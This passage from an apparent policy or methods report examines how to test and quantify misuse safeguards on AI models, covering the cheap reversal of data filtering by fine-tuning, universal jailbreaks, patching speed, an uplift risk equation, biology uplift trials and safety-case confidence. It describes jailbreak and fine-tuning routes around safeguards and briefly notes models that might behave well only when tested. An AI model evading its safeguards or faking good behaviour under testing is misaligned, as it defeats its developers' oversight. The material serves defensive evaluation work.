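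The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. This restored almost all the lost performance and took at most $79 of rented computing, even for the largest model. In its summary, AISI calls filtering "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", which seems to understate how easily fine-tuning reversed it.

The cost of undoing the filter rose with model size, roughly in proportion between the two largest models. If that trend continued, undoing it would cost about $8,000 for a model 100 times larger than the largest one tested. The invented attacker with $1,000 could not afford this, but a criminal group could. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used a single family of models, so this estimate is a rough guide at best. They also measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and left out the cost of finding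 the data, though most of the relevant protein data is public.

### What a test of an open-weight model must assume

When testing an open-weight model, testers should assume that an attacker has the parameters, has removed the refusals and classifiers, and can retrain the model. Attacking the released version with all its safeguards on would mostly measure how long an attacker takes to bypass safeguards they could simply remove.

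The test should therefore include fine-tuning, with the best relevant data the testers can get and at least as much money as the attacker in the threat model. An attacker with $1,000 could pay for 12 fine-tuning runs at $79 each, so one failed run is little evidence that the attacker would fail. Suppose a filtered model gives usable answers to 35 of the 100 questions about breaking into networks, and $500 of fine-tuning raises this to 65. The testers should report 65 as the capability available to this attacker and $500 as the evasion cost. Maiwald and colleagues tested only one form of fine-tuning and point out that cheaper attacks may exist, so even a careful estimate of the cost could be too high.

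If the testers can't get the data an attacker might have, they can use an unfiltered version of the same model to estimate what successful fine-tuning would restore. Training a second large model is expensive. Smaller pairs of filtered and unfiltered models cost less, but testing them would probably understate both the effect of the filter and the effort needed to undo it, since both grew with model size in the protein study.

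The safety margin also has to cover years instead of months, because copies of the model may remain in use while computing gets cheaper and coding agents get better at fine-tuning them.

Open-weight models also limit how long a closed model's safeguards can delay an attacker. In July 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, even a perfect system of identity checks and bans on a new closed model would keep that level of hacking ability from the public for only about half a year.

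## Calculating residual risk from test results

Comparing test results with a limit on harm requires converting hours of attack and numbers of answers into expected harm. The example safety case does this with a calculation called the uplift model. AISI developed it with Redwood Research, MIT and the training programme MATS. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* links to an interactive version.

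In this calculation, safeguards reduce risk by slowing attackers down. Attackers who spend two of every three days getting past safeguards make a third of the progress they would otherwise make, so fewer of them succeed before giving up.

### Inputs and equations

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *a* | Attempts per year to cause one kind of harm |
| *D* | Expected harm from each successful attempt |
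| *T* | Time an attacker invests in an attempt, which varies from person to person |
| *p_none*(*t*) | Chance of success for someone who invests time *t* with no AI model available |
| *p_pre*(*t*) | The same chance with the pre-mitigation model |
| *p_post*(*t*) | The same chance with the post-mitigation model |
| *Q* | Harmful requests an attacker makes per day with the pre-mitigation model |
| *E*(*r*) | Total time an attacker needs to get *r* requests past the safeguards |

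Specialists in the threat estimate the first four, and capability tests help them estimate *p_pre* and *Q*. The red team's results supply *E*(*r*), and the calculation then produces *p_post*.

The residual risk of the released model is

*R_post* = *aD* ∫ *p_post*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *f*(*t*) describes how common each length of attempt is. The integral is an average. For each length of attempt, it multiplies the share of attackers who invest that much time by their chance of success, then adds up the results. Multiplying the average by the number of attempts gives the expected successes per year, and multiplying those by *D* gives the expected harm.

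The formula for *R_none*, the risk without the AI model, is the same except that *p_none* replaces *p_post*. The added risk, called "uplift" in the safety case, is *R_post* − *R_none*.

The safety case's equation for *R_none* contains *p_pre* where it should have *p_none*. This is almost certainly a misprint, since *p_none* is defined for this purpose. Anyone who copied the equation as printed would subtract the unguarded model's risk from the guarded model's risk. Any safeguard that slowed attackers down would then make the release look safer than having no AI model at all.

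The remaining equation connects the red team's results to the success curves:

*p_post*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p_pre*(*r*/*Q*)

An attacker using the unguarded model completes *r* requests in *r*/*Q* days. With the guarded model, the same requests take *E*(*r*) days longer, so the attacker gets the same answers, and therefore has the same chance of success, but later. For example, if ten requests take ten days with the unguarded model and getting them past the safeguards takes another 20, the attacker's chance of success after 30 days with the guarded model is the same as after ten days with the unguarded one.

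### An example with ten attempts a year

Suppose ten people a year attempt a slow and difficult attack. Half of them invest 30 days, 30% invest 90 days and 20% invest 180 days. Each attacker makes one request a day, and getting each request past the safeguards takes two extra days. All the figures are invented, and each success curve starts at zero and is linear between the values in the table.

| Time invested | Share of attackers | Success with no AI | With the pre-mitigation model | With the post-mitigation model |
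|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.33% |
| 90 days | 30% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 180 days | 20% | 1% | 8% | 2.5% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.040 | 0.330 | 0.097 |

Without AI, the expected number of successes per year is 10 × (0.5 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 1%), or 0.040, which is one every 25 years. The unguarded model raises the rate to about one every three years.

The last column comes from the equation for *p_post*. Each request now takes three days instead of one, so an attacker who spends 90 days gets only 30 requests answered. Their chance of success is 1%, the same as for an attacker who spends 30 days with the unguarded model. Attackers who spend 180 days get 60 requests answered, so their chance is 2.5%, halfway between 1% and 4%.

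The safeguards cut the added successes from 0.290 to 0.057 a year, removing about 80% of the added risk. The misprinted equation would have given −0.233, wrongly implying that releasing the model prevents about one attack every four years.

Removing 80% of the added risk may still not be enough. If each success killed 1,000 people, the guarded model would add 57 expected deaths a year. A developer with a limit of one expected death a year would need safeguards that removed about 99.7% of the added risk. For hacking, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that keeping the added damage from a highly capable model below $1 billion a year would require cutting attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what an unrestricted public service gives them. They chose the inputs for illustration, so the figure is only a rough target.

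The uplift model can also give a nonsensical answer when safeguards are very strong. If each request took nine extra days, the equation would give 0.026 successes a year, fewer than with no AI. A few attackers might waste time this way, but a sensible one would stop using the AI and do at least as well as before. Testers should therefore never let *p_post* fall below *p_none*. With that correction, nine extra days per request would bring the added risk in the example to zero.

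### When one jailbreak is enough

Now suppose an attacker can find a universal jailbreak in seven days and use it for every later request without further work. Someone who has 30 days to spend uses seven of them to find the jailbreak and works for the other 23 as if the model had no safeguards. Their chance of success is 0.77%. For the 90-day and 180-day attackers, the chances are 3.65% and 7.69%. The expected total is 0.302 successes a year, so about 90% of the added risk remains.

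Time to first breach therefore does not measure residual risk. The safeguards that hold for seven days leave more than four times as much added risk as those that take attackers two days to breach for each request, even though their time to first breach is 3.5 times as long. A one-off search would have to take about three months to protect as well as a two-day delay on every request.

The red-teamers Ana and Ben, who each got 30 answers in 40 hours, show the same difference on a smaller scale. Suppose the attackers in this case worked eight hours a day and faced the same delays as Ana or Ben. Ana's delay of 80 minutes per answer would remove 17% of the added risk. Ben's delay, nearly all of it in the 38 hours before he found his jailbreak, would remove 8%. If replacing banned accounts raised Ana's total time from 40 hours to 100, her delay would remove 35% instead of 17%, because the attackers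 would also have to keep replacing accounts.

Much of the published evidence on safeguards concerns the first breach, such as the seven hours that AISI's expert needed to breach the better defended of two models. If an attacker in the example needed one working day to get past the safeguards and no extra time afterwards, the safeguards would remove only about 1.4% of the added risk. The fortyfold improvement that AISI measured could therefore make almost no difference to the harm. AISI's six-hour search for a GPT-5.5 jailbreak also had to be done only once, and The Decoder reports that the jailbreak worked in multi-step agent tasks as well as on single requests.

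AISI's times are still useful. A novice would probably need far longer than an expert, and might never succeed. If finding a jailbreak took most people six months, the safeguards would protect very well in the example, even though the search only has to be done once. But testers would have to show that novices need that long and can't get the jailbreak from someone else.

The same issue applies to prices. The $14,000 minimum for the two strongest models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is the cost of finding what FAR.AI calls a "reusable key". If a key cost exactly $14,000, a novice with $30,000, the limit in the example safety case, could pay for one and have $16,000 left. If each answer cost $14,000, the novice could afford only two answers. FAR.AI warns that its figures are not market prices.

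### How patching changes the cost

Patching is valuable largely because it forces an attacker to keep finding new jailbreaks instead of finding just one. In the example, suppose the developer blocks each jailbreak after it has been used for some number of days, and the attacker then needs another seven days to find a new one.

| Days of use before the jailbreak stops working | Expected successes per year | Share of added risk remaining |
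|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.086 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.178 | 48% |
| 30 | 0.256 | 74% |
| No patch | 0.302 | 90% |

If a jailbreak is patched after three days, safeguards that looked nearly worthless do slightly better than safeguards that take an attacker two days to evade for each request. Patching after a month helps much less. Any published estimate of the effort needed to evade safeguards should therefore include how quickly jailbreaks are patched, along with evidence that the patch works. If an attacker could get around the patch in an hour by changing a few words, the figure for unpatched jailbreaks would be a better guide.

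Anthropic makes a similar separation in a draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which it published in July 2026. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. The rating depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many tasks it works on
- how much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
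- how easily an attacker can obtain the technique in the first place

The last two correspond roughly to the recurring and one-off parts of *E*(*r*). When Anthropic scores how much effort a jailbreak takes to use, it assumes the attacker already has it, so a technique that took months to find can still be rated easy to use.

Anthropic then adds the four scores, which fits the uplift model less well. A jailbreak that is very hard to find gets a lower total, even though that difficulty may matter little once someone has the jailbreak and can use it for months. Anthropic lets reviewers raise the final rating, for example when no fix is available in the near term, but doesn't let them lower it below the calculated rating.

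Averaging attackers' search times before calculating risk can also understate the risk. Suppose half the attackers find a permanent jailbreak immediately, the other half would need 180 days, and all of them can work without AI at any time. Using the average search time of 90 days for everyone gives an expected total of 0.100 successes a year. Calculating the risk for each half separately and then averaging the results gives 0.185, and the risk added by AI is more than twice as high. The safety case defines *E*(*r*) as a random variable, so testers should use the whole range of red-team results instead of a single typical time.

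### The six assumptions

According to the safety case, some of the uplift model's assumptions are false, but developers can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This is difficult to do. The table starts from the version of the example with two extra days per request and changes one assumption at a time. For the change in harm, it counts a success that is 50% more harmful as 1.5 successes.

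| Change to the example | Added successes per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.057 |
| Another 100 people a year make ten-day attempts, which can succeed | 0.134 |
| The AI model's availability doubles the number of attempts | 0.153 |
| In one year out of ten, a shared jailbreak removes the evasion cost for everyone | 0.080 |
| The AI model makes each success 50% more harmful | 0.105 |
| Half the requests need no evasion | 0.118 |
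| Experts set *Q* at three requests a day instead of one | None |

The uplift model assumes that novices can cause large-scale harm only if they spend at least two weeks on the attempt. If this is true, leaving out shorter attempts doesn't underestimate the risk. The assumption was plausible for the slow process the safety case describes, but it isn't conservative, because short attempts are likely to be more common than long ones. AI could also make it false by cutting a month's work to a week. A developer should recheck the two-week cut-off whenever it releases a more capable model.

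The next assumption is that a fixed number of attempts occurs each year, spread evenly over time. But an AI model that makes an attack look feasible could attract people who would otherwise never have tried. Anterola and colleagues allow for this by calculating expected harm as the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success, and letting AI change all three. In their main estimate for hacking, AI raises the number of attempts and, for some kinds of attacker, the chance of success, but does not change the harm per success.

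Doubling the attempts in the example multiplies the added risk by 2.7 rather than 2, because the no-AI total stays at 0.040. A developer can correct for this by estimating *a* separately with and without the AI model. Without this correction, the estimate of added risk may instead be too high, since strong safeguards could deter some people from trying. The timing of attempts matters less for a yearly average, unless many people start at once because someone has published a jailbreak.

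The uplift model also treats attempts as independent. If each attacker's chance of success were correct, this assumption wouldn't change the expected number of successes, because expected values add even when attempts are correlated. It would still affect how successes cluster, so many years could have few successes and one could have a great many. The larger problem is that attackers share jailbreaks, so assuming independence is likely to understate each attacker's chance of success, and therefore the risk, unless the estimate of *E*(*r*) already includes the chance of getting a jailbreak from someone else.

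The calculation also assumes that the AI model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. This leaves out any effect on the size of the harm or on attackers' money, equipment and morale. An attacker who is making good progress may keep going for longer. If the AI model encouraged the 30-day attackers in the example to carry on for 90 days, the total would rise from 0.097 to 0.130 successes a year. But an attacker who fears arrest may give up sooner. The assumption could therefore make the estimate too low or too high, so developers need a separate argument about which effects are likely to be larger.

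The calculation also assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would to an unguarded model. Real attackers may instead use a textbook for the questions that the safeguards block most reliably, or turn to a rival model. FAR.AI thinks someone who meets a refusal will probably try several models. If half the requests needed no evasion, the added risk would double, so this assumption can lead to a serious underestimate. The no-AI curve should already include what attackers can do with textbooks and rival models, but combining these with the guarded model may be more dangerous than using any of them alone.

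The equation also adds evasion time to working time, which can overstate the delay. Someone waiting a week for a delivery could spend that week looking for a jailbreak and lose no time. However, the equation also treats a jailbroken answer as being as useful as an unguarded one, which overstates the risk when jailbreaks make answers worse. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report both how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs once they have. The first helps to estimate *E*(*r*), and the second shows whether *p_post* should be lower than the equation's result.

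GovAI's paper also calls for a separate report on each major way of offering a model, because safeguards can differ between platforms and tiers of access. A developer should run the calculation separately for each one. Attackers will tend to choose the least protected option they can reach, so averaging across all of a company's customers would make the safeguards look better than they are.

### Why a high request rate can understate risk

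The last of the six assumptions is that attackers want a fixed number of requests answered each day and gain little from more. The safety case recommends setting this number at an upper bound to be conservative. A higher number is more cautious for the patching test.

In the equation for *p_post*, however, a higher *Q* can lower the estimated risk. Suppose experts leave the *p_pre* curve unchanged but raise *Q* from one request a day to three. They now assume that each day's progress requires three answers. At two extra days per answer, one day of progress takes the attacker seven days in total instead of three. The expected successes fall to 0.037 a year, slightly below the no-AI figure, so the estimated added risk disappears.

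The experts have only assumed that attackers need more help to make the same progress, and the safeguards themselves are no better. If the evasion cost is a one-time cost for a permanent jailbreak, *Q* makes no difference. If each request has its own cost, a cautious developer should use a low value of *Q* in the equation, even if it uses a high limit in the patching test. Using the same "conservative" number for both could let weak safeguards pass.

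To choose conservative inputs, developers need to vary each one and use the value that gives the higher risk, because larger inputs don't always raise the result. The interactive version makes this fairly quick.

### Slow attacks and fast ones

The uplift model works best for attacks that take months and need many separate pieces of help. With two extra days per request, an attack that needs 60 answers takes 180 days instead of 60. In the example, attackers willing to spend 90 days would not be able to finish it. The delay also gives the developer time to notice the attack, ban the account or patch the jailbreak.

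An attack that needs three answers takes nine days instead of three, so everyone in the example would still have time to finish it. Safeguards can make little difference to such an attack unless they stop the attacker from getting any useful answers. It also matters less whether a delay is one-off or recurring, because the attacker makes too few requests for a recurring delay to add up.

*Q* is also hard to define for an AI agent. A single instruction can start hours of automated hacking, so the number of requests is a poor measure of how much help the attacker has received. Testers could count completed stages of an attack instead, but they would need evidence about how much evasion each stage takes. An agent may also finish a fairly long operation within a day, and having to spend two extra days on evasion first would hardly discourage someone prepared to spend a month.

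Measures outside the AI company, such as making critical infrastructure harder to attack, can also reduce the risk from a fast attack. According to the safety case, its model can represent these measures. They lower *D* or the success curves instead of raising *E*(*r*), so they still work after someone breaks the safeguards. In the slow example, defences that halved every attacker's chance of success would halve the added risk, with or without a universal jailbreak.

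Quantitative work on hacking has often focused on attackers and their success rates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how many criminals of one type there are, how many attempts they make and how often they succeed. It notes that access to a model's abilities depends in practice on whether someone can get round its safeguards, and that modelling this explicitly will become more important as safeguards improve.

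For a fast attack, the most useful figure from a safeguard test is probably the share of attackers who get through before giving up. The requirement in the earlier hacking example capped this share at one in ten for people with $1,000 and 40 hours. Suppose 200 such people a year want to break into a company's network, and getting past the safeguards raises a person's chance of success by five percentage points. If one in ten gets through, the expected number of extra break-ins is 200 × 0.1 × 0.05, or one a year.

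The developer can also work backwards from the number of break-ins it will tolerate. If it will accept only one extra break-in every ten years, it needs safeguards that stop all but one in 100 of these people. To show that its safeguards do this, it would have to hire at least 299 attackers, and all of them would have to fail.

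## Judging how far to trust the risk estimate

A developer with results from 299 hired attackers knows fairly well what share of attackers get past its safeguards. To estimate the number of break-ins, it also needs to know how many people will try and how much the model would help them, and it can't learn either by hiring more attackers. The hacking example used invented figures for these, 200 people a year and five percentage points. If the true figures were 600 people and 15 points, the risk would be nine times as high with the same safeguards.

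### The evidence for each input

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) is probably the best-documented public attempt to find such figures. It estimates the chance that one person, or a group of up to five, deliberately starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti drew on case studies, interviews and surveys, and rated the evidence for each input. The table gives the main estimates before any contribution from AI, with 90% ranges where Righetti provides them.

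| Input | Estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money to try | 150,000 biology PhDs (40,000 to 400,000), 20 million science graduates (10 to 40 million) | High |
| Share still trying after six months, of those who try for one | 16% (7% to 40%) | Medium |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% of the PhDs, 1% of the graduates | Low |
| Share who would try in a given year | 0.3 per million PhDs, 0.03 per million graduates | Low |
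| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% (10% to 40%) | Low |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million (100,000 to 10 million) | High |

The number of attempts depends on how many people are able to try and how many want to. Researchers can count people with degrees, but hardly anyone can count how many of them want to try. At a rate of 0.3 per million a year, one of the 150,000 PhDs would try about every 22 years, and researchers can't tell from public records whether the true rate is several times higher or lower. Righetti suggests that national security agencies may have private data, which is another reason to involve them in the estimate.

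Righetti compared several imperfect sources on how long attackers persist. Case studies of terrorist plots suggested that 37% to 64% of plotters keep going for six months, while experts and forecasters put the figure for biological attacks at about 15%. As a sanity check, Righetti also looked at how long people stick to diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. The choice of figure affects the risk estimate. In the earlier example with ten attempts a year, one attacker in five kept going for 180 days. If half did, and only one in five stopped at 30 days, the guarded model would add 0.095 successes a year instead of 0.057.

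The width of a range is a poor guide to the quality of the evidence behind it. A range is sometimes narrow only because nobody has seen enough cases to know how wrong the estimate could be. The range for deaths spans a factor of 100 even though natural pandemics provide plenty of data, while the range for the chance that a deliberate release would spread spans only a factor of four, with little public evidence to support it.

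Righetti then supposed that AI let an extra 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and helped people plan an attack. The estimated annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) reviewed the work and gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

The overlap between the two ranges doesn't mean that AI might make no difference. If Righetti has underestimated the number of people with intent, both figures are too low by the same factor, and the sevenfold increase still holds. But the added risk is one figure minus the other, so if ten times as many people want to try as estimated, the AI adds ten times as many expected deaths.

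### Why quiet years prove little

Suppose one forecaster puts the annual chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% and another puts it at 1%. The chance of twenty years without one would be 97% under the lower forecast and 82% under the higher, so that record would favour the lower forecast by only 1.2 to 1. Rejecting the 1% forecast with 95% confidence would take 299 years without an epidemic, by the same calculation used for the 299 hired attackers, and AI would have to stay the same throughout. An epidemic would favour the higher forecast by nearly 7 to 1, but by then the estimate would have failed in its purpose.

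A single forecast near 50% is even harder to check, because neither outcome can show it to be wrong. Righetti mentions, for example, a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%.

Hacking is more common, so estimates of routine losses are easier to check, but the data are still badly skewed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* explains that attackers publish little about their failures, victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations, and figures more than a year old may no longer apply. Rare, very expensive attacks may also account for much of the expected damage. Predicting last year's ordinary ransomware losses is a useful test of a model, but a model that passes could still be very wrong about an attack that shuts down a power grid.

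### Trials with human participants

Uplift is the one input that researchers can measure by experiment. AISI asked people without a science background to write a protocol (laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible protocol than those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so multiplying the odds by 4.7 multiplies the chance of success by less than 4.7. For example, if 30% of the internet group had succeeded, the result would imply that about 67% of the AI group succeeded, or 2.2 times the internet group's rate.

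Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI also helps people do laboratory work. In summer 2025 they gave 153 novices access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use frontier models with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to a group that had the internet without AI. Participants got safety training but no instructions for the experiments. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which together served as a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The difference was not statistically significant.

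The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to succeed. Fewer did, which left only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five laboratory tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further on average, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps they tracked.

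Both results can be right, because a feasible protocol is only one of the things a person needs to succeed. Suppose AI raises the share of people with a feasible protocol from 30% to 67%, and one in ten of those people has the manual skill to carry it out. Then 3% of the internet group and 6.7% of the AI group would succeed. In groups of 77 people, that is about two successes versus five, and chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small.

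AI probably also helps less with laboratory work than with writing. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the upper end of the interval for the core tasks was 2.62 times the internet group's success rate, or about three times the odds. That is close to the lower end of AISI's interval. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills people learn by watching.

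Another study of written and computer-based work points the same way as AISI's. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (2.63 to 6.87). The AI models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The novices may therefore not have got all the help the models could give, and more practised users could gain more. Only 57 people took part, and ten of them did all the multiple-choice and short written tasks.

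In July 2026, Amazon published a much larger planning trial, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had 527 participants write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with help from an unreleased model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had been written with AI help. The researchers counted uplift as material only if the model produced a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people writing a new plan and for people improving an old one.

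Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then trained the model on adversarial examples and updated its content moderation, and a repeat test found no results above the thresholds. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts' estimates of success remain opinions.

The double requirement reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. If each comparison had a 70% chance of detecting a real gain and the two were independent, both would detect it only 49% of the time. The test of improved plans, by contrast, may overstate AI's effect. Participants wrote a plan on one day without AI and revised it on another day with AI, but no group revised its plans without AI, so some of the measured gain may have come from having a second day to work on the plan.

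### Why trials age

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about six months after their trial ended. The trial mostly used models from the generation of Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, which are now several generations old. Those models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one of the core tasks. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, and people are getting better at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

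The internet group's results should stay valid longer, because its 6.6% success rate shows how hard the work is for a novice without AI, which new models don't change. A developer could use that rate to help set the no-AI success curve in the uplift calculation if it allows for what the trial left out. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project.

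Repeating a laboratory trial for every model is impractical. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of how models respond to dangerous biology questions, describes uplift studies as expensive, slow and ethically constrained. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the cheaper writing trials often and the laboratory trials occasionally. If people using a new model do much better on the writing tasks than people did with the old one, the old laboratory result is out of date. Until the laboratory trial is repeated, the 2.62 at the top of the pooled range is a safer input than the 1.42 in the middle, though even 2.62 could be too low.

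Developers also have to match the trial's participants to the attackers they are assessing, because a trial with novices can't support a risk estimate for a state programme. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift separately for different kinds of user. A state programme may gain less from AI in relative terms than a novice does, but a small improvement can matter more when the user already has specialists and advanced equipment.

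### Forecasts, risk models and tiers

The uplift calculation is one of several ways to combine evidence into a judgement about residual risk. The main alternatives differ in what they require and how they fail.

| Method | Inputs | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured forecast | Judgements from experts and skilled forecasters | A probability and a spread of opinion | Nobody can check the forecast of a rare catastrophe |
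| Scenario or Bayesian-network model | Estimates for each part of an attack | A range of expected harm | Errors multiply, and scenarios that the model leaves out count as zero |
| Qualitative tier | Capability tests and expert opinion | A label such as "medium" | The label doesn't show how much a safeguard reduced the risk |
| Safety case | Test results, company procedures and expert opinion | An argument that risk is below a limit | One false claim can undermine the conclusion |

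For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several milestones, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. This fivefold increase is close to Righetti's sevenfold one, but Righetti used data from the same survey, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be between independent estimates.

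Researchers can't check these forecasts directly, but they can test similar forecasters on questions that are answered sooner. Experts and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial. The prediction for the AI group was about five times too high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the risk of an outbreak would only double, presumably because attackers face obstacles besides laboratory work.

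Risk models break the forecast into parts. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading state agencies. Each type is modeled with four factors: the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. SaferAI first estimated these factors for a world with little or no AI, then asked experts how they would change if AI could solve particular tasks from hacking benchmarks.

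SaferAI linked the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity has a probability distribution that depends on the quantities feeding into it. A computer draws random values for every factor many times, which produces a range for the total harm. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances for its steps, each estimated on the assumption that the previous step worked. If an attack has six steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 26% of the time. If AI raises the chance for each step to 90%, the attack succeeds 53% of the time. Small errors in the estimates for each step compound in the same way.

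For seven of the nine types of attack, the network gave a higher expected loss with the AI of late 2025 than without it. This is weaker evidence about real-world risk than it seems, because human experts supplied estimates for only one type, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. Nine experts took part, and a language model playing five different experts supplied the estimates for the other eight types. Where researchers could compare the two, the humans expected a much larger increase in risk, in places more than ten times as large.

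The apparent reduction in risk from AI for two types of attack is partly a statistical accident, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than those in the no-AI estimates. Suppose an attack causes $1 million in damage nine times in ten and $50 million otherwise, an average of $5.9 million. An estimator who keeps the best guess of $1 million but forgets the rare disaster will cut the average by more than 80%, without believing that AI makes attacks any less harmful. SaferAI recommends against using its exact numbers for decisions and did not include a factor for safeguards.

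Some difficulties are common to all such models. SaferAI's general guide, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), uses expert judgement because historical data is so scarce. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends this by noting that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also relies on experts to estimate the risks of power plants. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since a reactor doesn't change its behaviour to get round its operators' precautions. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that cyber attacks can spread between connected systems, which a model of one attack on one company would miss.

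A company can apply qualitative tiers quickly and without inventing numbers. Gupta and colleagues' thresholds work this way, because a type of weapon either meets the standard for material uplift or doesn't. Tiers are a sensible way to decide which models need expensive safeguards, but they are much less useful for deciding whether those safeguards are good enough. If a safeguard halves the risk and the label stays at "medium", the developer can't tell from the label whether the work was worthwhile.

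### How doubt accumulates in a safety case

A safety case can include any of these estimates, but it must also justify every assumption behind the estimate. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* concludes that the AI assistant does not increase one class of risk above a set limit, and it divides this conclusion into smaller claims. The eleven lowest-level claims are listed below.

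| Claim | Evidence offered |
|---|---|
| The assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one known route to harm | Expert assessment of capability tests |
| The test requests represent what those novices would ask | Expert assessment |
| The safeguards under test are a cautious stand-in for the public ones | A comparison of patching speeds, plus expert assessment |
| The red team is more able than real novices, with similar resources and good incentives | How the developer hired, paid and equipped the team |
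| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Arguments that hidden misbehaviour is implausible |
| The time added for account bans is cautious | A second red team, plus expert assessment |
| The uplift calculation is cautious | Expert assessment |
| The forecast covers a sudden collapse of the safeguards | Simulations, plus expert assessment |
| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | Company policy |
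| The forecast risk is below the limit | The result of the calculation |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Company policy, and the lack of outsiders able to remove them |

Six of the eleven claims rest wholly or partly on expert assessment, including the claim that the uplift calculation is cautious. The claim about the model's behaviour is also weaker now than when it was made, because it relies partly on a 2025 judgement that models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer would have to argue this again for a model that can tell when it is being tested.

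The argument works only if all these claims hold. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident in each of five claims, and the claims are independent. The reviewer's confidence that all five hold is then 0.9⁵, or 59%. For all eleven claims in the table, at 90% each, that confidence is 31%.

Assuming that the claims are independent affects the result. If they were all true or all false together, because they depended on the same expert's judgement, confidence in all five would be 90%. If at most one of them could be false, the five doubts of 10% would add up to 50%, leaving confidence at 50%. A reviewer who doesn't know how the claims are related can therefore say only that confidence lies between 50% and 90%.

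Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a seven-part fragment of an argument that a model is unable to help with serious hacking. They calculated that 95% confidence in the fragment would require 99.3% confidence in every part. They doubted that anyone could justify such a figure for a claim about future events, and a complete safety case has many more parts.

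If one of the claims is false, the argument no longer shows that the risk is below the limit, but the risk may still be below it, so 59% confidence in the argument doesn't imply a 41% chance of disaster. The estimate should still include the possibility that the argument is wrong. Suppose the developer calculates one expected death a year if all five claims hold, and reviewers think the figure would be 20 if any of them failed. The overall expectation is then 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × 20, or about 8.8 deaths a year. Nearly all of that comes from cases where the argument is wrong, so the developer could reduce the estimate more by checking the weakest claim than by refining the calculation.

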